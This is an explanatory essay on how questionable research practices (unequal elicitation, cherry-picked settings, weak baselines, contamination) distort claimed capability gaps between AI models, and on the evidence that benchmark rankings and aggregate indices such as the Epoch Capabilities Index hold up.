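# Questionable research practices in AI capability experiments and the capability gaps they are used to claim

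## What a claim about a capability gap says, and what can distort it

A capability gap is a difference in what two AI models can do. Developers, academics and critics try to measure such gaps by running both models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and comparing the scores. Many things besides ability can widen or narrow the difference between two scores, and few of them involve lying. Psychologists faced the same problem in their own experiments around 2010. They called its source "questionable research practices", meaning choices in running or reporting a study that can mislead but fall short of fraud, whether or not they are deliberate.

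The usual claim is that model B is more capable than model A because it scores x points more. OpenAI's November 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, and 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 had launched with a similar comparison, scoring 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2 against 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

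A reader who accepts a claim about a capability gap assumes both that the difference in test scores comes from the models and that it reflects a more general difference in ability.

### The five parts of an observed difference

For the first step it helps to write the observed difference as a sum:

> observed difference = real difference + test conditions + selection + prior exposure + sampling error

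- The real difference is the gap that would remain if both models took the same test under the stated conditions, over and over, with every result published and no leaks.
- Test conditions are the points one model gains because the evaluator gave it better tools, more time or a more carefully written prompt.
- Selection is the amount by which the published results favour one model, compared with everything the researchers ran.
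- Prior exposure is the points a model owes to having met the test material, or something close to it, before or during the test.
- Sampling error is luck, both in which tasks the test happens to contain and in how a model's variable answers fell on the day.

Any of the last four can be negative, so they can hide a gap as well as inflate one. If B leads by 6 points, 2 of those points could be real, 3 could come from a bigger computing budget and 1 could be luck. The real gap could also be 9 points, with B losing 3 because the evaluator ran it with tools it handles badly.

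One way to isolate a distortion is to test a model against itself, so that the real difference is zero. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* did this by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical work at the command line, under six different limits on memory and processing power, with everything else fixed. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest. That is more than chance would readily explain (p < 0.01), and often more than the gap between leading models.

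Astra's 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 shows how hard it is for outsiders to separate the parts of a gap. OpenAI compared Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting with Fable at its maximum, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra also has a maximum setting, so this mismatch may well have lowered its score. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model took over from Fable. Those nine tasks are 7.4% of the test, so Fable's average over all 122 would be 7.4 points higher if it fully solved all nine than if it failed them all. That difference is larger than Astra's lead.

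The second step, from score to ability, can fail even when the measured gap contains only the real difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, combines many of them into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The mix of tests matters just as much to the index published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, where Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that two revisions to the list of tests, about a week apart, cut that lead to 57–55 and then to a tie at 53.

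### How a capability test runs

Two pieces of software do most of the work in a modern test. The test harness presents the tasks to the model, runs the attempts and scores them. The scaffold sits around the model and gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can act, look at the result and act again. Anyone who tests an "agent" is testing model and scaffold together, as the engineers behind Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* point out. (Company announcements and news reports often say "harness" for either, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

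A test then goes roughly as follows, with a choice at every step. Many of the sizes below come from Epoch AI, which measured some itself and collected others from developers. They are for models that are now at least a generation old.

1. The evaluator picks the tasks. The choices are which benchmark, which version of it, and whether to run the whole thing. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, for its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble.
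2. The evaluator picks the exact model: the checkpoint (one saved version of it), the reasoning setting, and the service that hosts it. Some hosts of open models cut answers short or return errors, which then count as failures. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.
3. The test harness wraps each task in a prompt and sets how much randomness the model's answers will have. Four public versions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, use different wordings and three different default levels of randomness. When Epoch AI varied these settings on one model, its average ranged from 74% to 80%, which on so few questions could be chance.
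4. If the task calls for action, the evaluator chooses a scaffold. Switching scaffolds moved GPT-5 by up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The effect is larger on weaker models, so the parts of the sum above are not fully independent of each other.
5. The model works within a test-time budget: the tokens (units of text), turns, hours or money it may spend. The evaluator sets that budget, along with the memory and processing power of the machine.
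6. The model makes one attempt or several, and the evaluator decides how many count.
7. A grader scores the result. It may be a program, a person or a second AI model, and the choice of that second model can shift scores noticeably.
8. The evaluator boils the scores down to one number and sets it beside a baseline, the older or rival model, or method, that serves as the point of comparison. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list the baseline among the basic elements of any such evaluation. The choices here are which baseline, and which runs to average or drop. For its index, for instance, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings.

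Scaffolds can matter far more than those older figures suggest. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that run used a special software layer, and the model scored 62.7%, about 37 points lower, with the benchmark's standard one.

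The last step can continue after publication. OpenAI changed several figures in the same announcement within hours of posting it. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it states false things as fact) fell from 4.2% to 2%, and some scores for Anthropic's models went down, according to IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Fortune. The company called these corrections and added that most results vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run, which fairly describes steps 2 to 6.

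A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves each task with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 75% and k = 3, that is about 98%, while the chance that all three attempts succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. A chart that compares one model's pass@3 with another's pass@1 could therefore show a 23-point gap between two identical models.

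Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to draw out a model's best performance. It covers prompts, tools, scaffolds and budget, which mostly correspond to steps 3 to 6. Treating both models identically can still distort the comparison, since a scaffold may suit one of them better. If the evaluator instead tailors the setup to each model, they can end up tuning to the test. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial products for finding out what the best models can do, but a single published number often has to serve both purposes.

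### Where the idea of questionable research practices comes from

The phrase "questionable research practices" goes back at least to a 1992 report by the US National Academies, which used it to separate dubious habits from misconduct. The practices became a pressing concern in psychology two decades later. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, asked how often a researcher would find an effect where none exists. At the conventional 5% threshold, that should happen one time in twenty. They generated 15,000 random samples for each scenario, starting from a design with two groups of 20 observations and no true difference between them. They analysed each sample in the several ways a flexible researcher might try, and counted a false positive if any analysis was significant.

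| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Choose between two related outcome measures, or average them | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Choose measures and add observations | 14.4% |
| The same, and control for gender or not | 30.9% |
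| All four | 60.7% |

They called such free choices researcher degrees of freedom. They also ran a real experiment, in which students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard a control song (p = .040). Every number in the write-up was true, but it left out that 34 students had taken part rather than 20, that there had been a third song, and that the team had checked for significance after every ten or so participants. Without an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the result was far from significant (p = .33).

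These freedoms have close counterparts in AI tests. Using several benchmarks is like using several outcome measures, rerunning a test is like collecting extra observations, changing the prompt or scaffold is like adding an optional control, and leaving out a rival model is like dropping a condition. The 61% figure does not apply to AI comparisons, because it is the chance of finding an effect where there is none, and two different AI models nearly always differ somewhat. The more likely harm is a gap of the wrong size. But the mechanism is the same, and machine-learning researchers have since catalogued such practices in their own field.

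In a 2012 survey, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 2,155 American psychologists about ten questionable research practices. The share admitting to each ranged from 1.7%, for falsifying data, to 66.5%, for leaving some of a study's measures out of the paper. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that several questions were ambiguous, and that having done something once is little evidence of how often it happens. They asked 1,138 German psychologists both whether they had done each thing and in what share of their published findings. Nagy, Hergert and colleagues (2025), in *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology*, put the resulting estimates at about a fifth of the earlier ones. The objection also applies to AI, because a list of occasions on which some developer chose a flattering setting does not show what share of published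 gaps is inflated.

Nagy and colleagues also agreed on a definition by consensus and catalogued 40 practices under it. These are ways of handling data that are "likely to produce misleading conclusions, typically in the interest of the researcher", and they fall between fraud and random error. In an AI test, inventing a score would be fraud, and a server crash that loses some of a model's answers without anyone noticing would be random error. It would be a questionable practice for a team to try two scaffolds and publish only the result that gives its own model the bigger lead, without mentioning the other scaffold.

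The definition leaves out intention because people also do these things from ignorance or social pressure. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that they had themselves dropped inconvenient measures and participants. By their account, everyone knew this was wrong, but only in the way that jaywalking is wrong, until the simulations persuaded them that it was closer to robbing a bank. Leaving out intention is also practical, because an outsider judging an AI comparison may be able to see what choice was made but can almost never tell why.

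### What rests on these claims

Customers use benchmark scores to decide which models to deploy, and regulators use them too. Carro and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several key provisions. Developers also apply capability thresholds to their own models. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, and it went first to a restricted group of organisations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that OpenAI offers a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved security customers. Forecasters extrapolate the trend in scores to estimate what models will do next.

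Inflating a capability gap can keep a useful model from people who need it or make progress look faster than it is, while hiding a gap can put a model with a dangerous ability on general release before anyone has prepared for it.

People who study these comparisons disagree about how far to trust them. Some argue that the experiments create much of the gap they report, through unequal conditions, selective reporting and leaked tests. Others reply that these flaws mostly affect individual scores, not rankings or long-run trends. They can cite Epoch AI's finding that most developers' own GPQA scores agree closely with independent runs. Still others worry that published tests understate what current models can do because their tools are too weak, their budgets too small or their tasks too easy.

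## The view that experiments create much of the reported gap

Some researchers hold that much of the gap in many published capability comparisons comes from how people run and report the experiments. To support this, they have to show that inflating a gap is easy, that researchers have reasons to do it, and that it happens often enough, and widens gaps enough, to matter. How often it happens is by far the hardest part to establish.

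### A catalogue of 44 practices

The main catalogue for machine learning, *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024), describes 44 practices in three groups.

- Contamination covers the ways in which information about the test reaches the model or the people building it. Leaked questions are the obvious case.
- Cherrypicking means trying several baselines, settings or benchmarks and reporting the ones that flatter the new model. Private testing on public leaderboards, where a developer enters many versions and shows only the best, belongs here.
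- Misreporting covers write-ups that mislead about what the researchers did or what their results mean. Overclaiming is one example. Another is the "superfluous cog", a component that makes a method look more sophisticated without making it work better.

They added a set of amplifiers, which make the other practices do more damage.

Machine-learning researchers can easily cause some of this contamination without noticing. They normally keep three sets of data: one to train on, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set to use once at the end. A team that looks at its test score, adjusts the settings and tests again is fitting its model to the test, even if the model never trains on a test question. In *paper thoughts*, a commentary on the catalogue, Beckham argues that misunderstanding or ignorance of the difference between validation and test sets is very common.

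Leech and colleagues distinguish two forms of cherrypicking, "nerfing" and "hacking". Nerfing (a video-game term for weakening a character or weapon) means handicapping the baseline. Suppose a team spends a month refining the prompt and tools for its new model, then runs last year's model on default settings. If the old model scores 60% but would have scored 66% with the same care, the reported gap is 6 points too large.

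In hacking, researchers run both models under the same settings but choose those settings after seeing the results. Suppose a team tries five prompts on both models and the new model's leads are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 5 points. The team publishes the 5-point lead, although the average was 1.4.

If a paper lists each model's settings, a careful reader can sometimes spot nerfing because the settings differ. Hacking is much harder to catch, since the published settings match and every number is true. It can also produce a gap between two equally good models. For example, if the measured difference between them varies by chance from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the most favourable of five independent prompts will show a lead of about 2.3 points on average.

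### Why flattering comparisons get published

Leech and colleagues blame incentives. Researchers certify their own records, because the team that announces a best-ever score usually also ran the rival model, chose its settings and decided which results to publish. Companies use launch announcements to sell their models, and include benchmark tables and charts much like those in a research paper.

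Academics have less to sell, but their careers depend on publishing. According to Beckham, reviewers want novelty and record scores, and an honest researcher cannot control how a model will score on an unseen test set. The researcher can, however, control the validation score by trying settings until the new method beats every baseline. This tempts researchers to treat the two sets as one.

A company's motive to exaggerate is weak evidence that any particular gap is exaggerated. Customers can try the old and new models side by side, and rivals can rerun the tests, which limits how far a company can exaggerate. But experiments can inflate a gap without much bad faith. Researchers spend more time tuning the model they are building than the one they want to beat, and in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) called this extra tuning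 "nearly unavoidable".

### What happened when researchers tuned the baselines equally

Leech and colleagues concede that their catalogue shows what could go wrong but not how often it does or by how much. To find out how much, someone has to redo a published comparison and put as much effort into the baseline as into the new method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines a strong baseline as one that researchers tuned with at least as much care and computing power as their own method.

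Several teams ran such audits between 2017 and 2020, on kinds of AI that are now mostly of historical interest. Most of the tuning concerned hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training, such as how fast a model learns.

Melis and colleagues compared three designs for language models. The LSTM, from 1997, was the usual baseline. The other two, both from 2016, were the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design found by automated search. Both had outperformed the LSTM in published results. The team gave all three designs the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and used the same automatic tuner to find the best settings for each, which took thousands of trials. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The table shows the results for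 models of similar size on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text.

| Design | As first published | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM improved by 10.7 points, while the newer designs improved by only 3.2 and 4.3. The newer designs had led the LSTM by 3.6 and 5.0 points, but now trailed it by 3.9 and 1.4. The team considered a difference of 1.0 reliable in this setup.

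Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup happened to suit the LSTM. But another group, working in parallel, had tuned an LSTM of the same size to a score of 57.3. The LSTM also won on a second collection of text, and the designs scored about the same on a third. The safest reading is that the newer designs' published lead came mostly from tuning, and that the three designs were about equally good.

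A baseline's score can also vary widely before anyone tunes it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of TRPO, an algorithm that learns by trial and error from rewards. Each implementation trained a network of the same size to make a simulated animal run, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher with a new method could therefore choose a baseline that scored less than a ninth as much as another and still accurately call it "TRPO".

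Default settings caused a similar problem. When Henderson and colleagues changed only the network, another algorithm, PPO, scored 2,790 on a hopping task with a small network and 61 with a larger one. A rival team that gave every method the larger network for fairness would have severely understated what PPO could do.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in image generation. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, they compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), then the leading kind of image generator. They used one architecture throughout and searched for good hyperparameters for each version on four sets of images. With enough searching and random restarts, most versions reached similar scores, and they found no evidence that any version consistently beat one proposed in the original GAN paper.

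In metric learning, which trains models to place similar images close together, papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, reran a range of methods with the same network and properly tuned settings. Most performed about equally well, and the team called the real improvement over the years "marginal at best". Unequal networks were part of the explanation. One widely cited 2017 paper had built its method on a stronger network than its competitors used. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on one set of images, against 41.1% for the competitors' network, and 43.5% against 33.9% on another. Musgrave and colleagues also found that most papers had picked their best model by its test score.

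These audits should worry anyone who reads benchmark tables, but their findings don't apply directly to today's launch announcements. The audits compared training methods whose true differences turned out to be small. Successive commercial models often also differ in size, data and computing power, so unequal treatment will more often exaggerate a gap than create one. Outsiders also cannot retrain a commercial model with better hyperparameters, but they can elicit its capabilities poorly through their choice of prompt, tools and budget.

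### Weak baselines in recent work

The habit persists in research. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collected results for AI methods that work on networks of linked data, and compared each paper's baselines with results other papers had already reported for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one baseline scored significantly below a previously published result. A paper may have many baselines, however, and the share of individual baseline results that fell significantly below published ones was 29.6% on the worst dataset.

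Language models have their own examples. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes how Chandak and colleagues (2025) went back to seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with improving models' reasoning. They failed to find the gains.<br>

The papers' scores for the models before the extra training were well below those others had already reported. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) also cites McGreivy and Hakim (2024), who reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves a class of physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the standard methods perform.

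A very small omission from the baseline can account for much of a reported gain. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined systems that repeatedly rewrite an AI agent's instructions and keep the versions that score better. Some of the gains reported for such systems are between 10 and 40 percentage points. Across 27 pairings of a model with a benchmark where the reported gain exceeded 3 points, adding a single sentence to the baseline recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The largest gains came from shortcuts in the evaluation and vanished when those were fixed.

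The choice of baseline can also determine the reported speedup almost by itself. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that speed up other software, the best code for one task ran 10.6 times faster than a naive starting file but only 2.03 times faster than the version the agent had been improving. The paper compares this with a speedup publicly claimed by the AI company Sakana, which fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times under a fair comparison with no change to the code.

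### How common the weaknesses are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Of the definitions that papers gave for the abilities they tested, 47.8% were contested. So even a fair comparison on many of these benchmarks would leave it unclear which ability the gap is in.

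The reviewers' judgments were somewhat noisy. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and those may be better or worse.

De Wynter (2025), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, covered more papers in less depth, using GPT-4o to label 2,054 of them. About 57% claimed a state-of-the-art (best so far) result, and only a quarter of those included a statistical test. Papers that made no such claim used tests more often, even though they had less need of them. The labels were about 92% accurate on a sample that de Wynter checked by hand, but they record only whether a test was present, not whether it was a good one.

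On benchmarks where one AI model grades another's answers, most leads are small enough that a missing test matters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gathered 60 published improvements that could go on a common scale from 0 to 5, and the median was 0.28 points, about the size of the measurement error. Some claimed improvements also fail when others try them. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested prompting techniques that researchers believed to improve reasoning and often found no consistent benefit.

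In *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper. They found at least one pitfall in every paper, and the papers themselves discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

The most common pitfall, present in 73.6% of the papers, was failing to identify the exact model. This makes a result hard to check but doesn't favour either side. The figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. De Wynter, who probably accepted looser descriptions, found that 73% of the relevant papers claiming a state-of-the-art result reported a model version.

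Still, model versions that share a name can perform very differently. One paper on detecting hateful posts said only that its method used GPT-4. Evertz and colleagues reran the method on three versions from the GPT-4 family and got accuracies of 88.7%, 82.5% and 77.2%. Anyone who used "GPT-4" as a baseline on this task could have moved the baseline by 11.5 points through the choice of version, and readers could not have known which version was used.

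## The view that rankings and trends survive the flaws

Many researchers who distrust published scores still trust how benchmarks rank models. A flaw that moves every model's score by a similar amount doesn't change the ranking, and errors that favour one model on one test often cancel out over many tests. If these researchers are right, a reader can believe that model B is ahead of model A, and that models are improving, without believing that B leads by exactly 6 points.

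### The ImageNet replication

The classic evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019 researchers had competed for almost ten years on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, and had often tuned their models directly on the public test images. Much of the apparent progress could therefore have come from fitting models to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets. They drew new pictures from the same sources, gave labellers the original instructions, and ran a decade's worth of models on both the old and new images.

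Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Even when an answer counted as correct if any of the model's top five guesses was right, the best ImageNet model lost 6 points, equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as a selection from the ImageNet results shows.

| Model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
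|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The scores lie close to a straight line:

> new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope matters most, and it was above 1 on both collections. If researchers had gained their points by fitting to the old images, the later, more accurate models should have lost the most on new ones, and the slope would have been below 1. Instead, a 10-point lead on the old ImageNet images became about 11 points on the new ones, and a 5-point lead on CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69, became about 8.5.

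Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. To see how much that could matter, they built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of photographs, varying only how many labellers had to agree that a picture fitted its category. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original figure to 2.1 points above it. That 14-point range is about as wide as the one covered by nearly all the neural networks they tested that came after AlexNet (2012). Even so, on all three sets, the models' accuracies stayed close to a straight line when plotted against their original accuracies.

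This is strong evidence that years of competition on a public test don't necessarily change the ranking of models greatly. The evidence is weaker for models with close scores, which launch announcements usually compare, because the model that ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones. Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out a kind of overfitting that affects every model's score about equally.

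They also changed only the test and not the models, so a badly tuned baseline will do badly on the new images as well as the old ones. When Melis and colleagues retuned the language models in the audit described earlier, their ranking reversed.

### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases a general account of benchmarks on results like these. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the familiar complaints that competition invites gaming, researchers overfit, and scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts all of them. He still thinks benchmarks worked, because rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

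His best example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers built to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This test goes further than the replication by Recht and colleagues because it tests the designs themselves, not just particular trained copies.

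Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to today's language models, for two main reasons. One is that they train on huge and largely unknown collections of web text, so a worse model can outscore a better one because it has seen more material like the test. His remedy is to give every model the same practice on the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this remedy, reporting that the model rankings from two mathematics benchmarks agreed much more after such practice.

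The other reason is that modern leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking, which raises the same difficulties as combining votes. For example, a leaderboard might rank two models, A and B, by their average place over three tasks. If A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on the third, A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are then added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average place worsens to 2 and B's stays at 1.67. B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt says adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks in this way.

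Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), says in its introduction that he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. So he strongly supports rankings of image classifiers but is much more cautious about rankings of current models.

### Do agents keep their order?

Agents add a further difficulty because the scaffold can change one model's score by as much as 28 points (Starace, 2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*). The evidence people cite for stable agent rankings comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which collected results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

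Ndzomga tested whether evaluators could save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. He tried several methods of using some agents' results to choose a subset of tasks, then tried to predict how other agents would do on the whole benchmark. The table shows the best method's results on each benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was perfect, and R² is the share of the variation in scores that the prediction captured.

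| Agents held back for the prediction | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Those that arrived later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All those using one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Predictions of scores got much worse as the held-back agents became less like the rest, while predictions of order barely worsened. Even with a whole scaffold held back, the predicted order was right for about 90% of pairs. Ndzomga's explanation is that stretching or shifting the whole scale changes every score but not the order.

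Ndzomga tested whether part of a benchmark reproduces the full benchmark's ranking of agents, with each agent keeping its own scaffold. He did not test whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes, and seven of his eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that how well model rankings hold up across scaffolds depends heavily on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that different scaffolds rank the same models identically, agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. The estimates are rough, but their 95% intervals (0.63 to 0.95 and 0.00 to 0.58) do not overlap.

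A much smaller experiment shows what a low figure can mean. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet led Claude Haiku by one task out of 15 under three scaffolds and by three tasks under a fourth, while GPT-4o tied with Haiku under one scaffold and with Sonnet under another. Much of this variation could be due to chance, since Sonnet solved two more tasks when it was rerun with nothing changed.

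### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one benchmark can misorder models, the natural remedy is to use many. That also helps with trends, because a single benchmark stops showing progress once models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes this approach, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. (Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.)

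The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them to the expected score with a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. A model with a single capability value can therefore score very differently on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini has an index value of 142 and scores 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier, but 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

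Overlapping results put all the models on the same scale. For example, an easy benchmark X and a hard benchmark Y might both have a slope of 0.1.

1. Model A takes both tests and scores 88% on X and 50% on Y. By the formula, A is 20 points above X's difficulty and level with Y's, so Y is 20 points harder than X.
2. An old model, B, takes only X and scores 50%. It is level with X, and so 20 points below A.
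3. A new model, C, takes only Y and scores 73%. That puts it 10 points above Y, and so 10 points above A.

C is therefore 30 points ahead of B, though the two never took the same test. The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two.

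An index like this is harder to manipulate than a single score. A developer can train towards one benchmark, or advertise the one its model wins, but raising a model's index score takes better results on many tests by different authors. Epoch AI runs some of those tests and takes others from independent leaderboards, which publish results good or bad. An odd score also stands out, because the curve predicts how well a model should do on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

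Averaging also shrinks independent errors. If the error on each benchmark has a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in a plain average of nine benchmarks has a standard deviation of 1 point.

Some outside evidence suggests that the index measures something real. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the size of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A rise that large is very unlikely to be noise in a few tests.

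### Where the view falls short

The size of a capability gap can vary widely between benchmarks even when the ranking of models stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but scores rise much more steeply with capability on ARC-AGI. Models with index values of 140 and 150 should score 39% and 59% on WeirdML, and 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI. A developer could honestly report the same capability gap as 20 points or 47, depending on the benchmark.

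The index turns both into a gap of 10, but its units also need careful interpretation. Epoch AI says that a 10-point step should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. This seems right, because a curve of a different shape could keep the models in nearly the same order while changing the distances between them. The objection does less to weaken the claim that one model is ahead of another, or that the best models keep improving.

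Errors that benchmarks share are a bigger threat to the ranking itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* observes that researchers usually defend benchmarks as a compass, which only has to point the right way, while critics attack them as certificates of how good a model is. But a compass can be biased too, and averaging many benchmarks won't remove a bias they all share. In the example of nine benchmarks, a shared error of 2 points would still be 2 points after averaging.

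Training for benchmarks in general can also distort comparisons between models. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much better how to raise scores than anyone knows how to create meaningful tests at the frontier. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) train for benchmarks more aggressively than others, so the index may understate how far those models trail proprietary ones. The index and time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024, but their agreement doesn't prove that it did, because, as the forum post points out, a flaw common to both could produce the same result.

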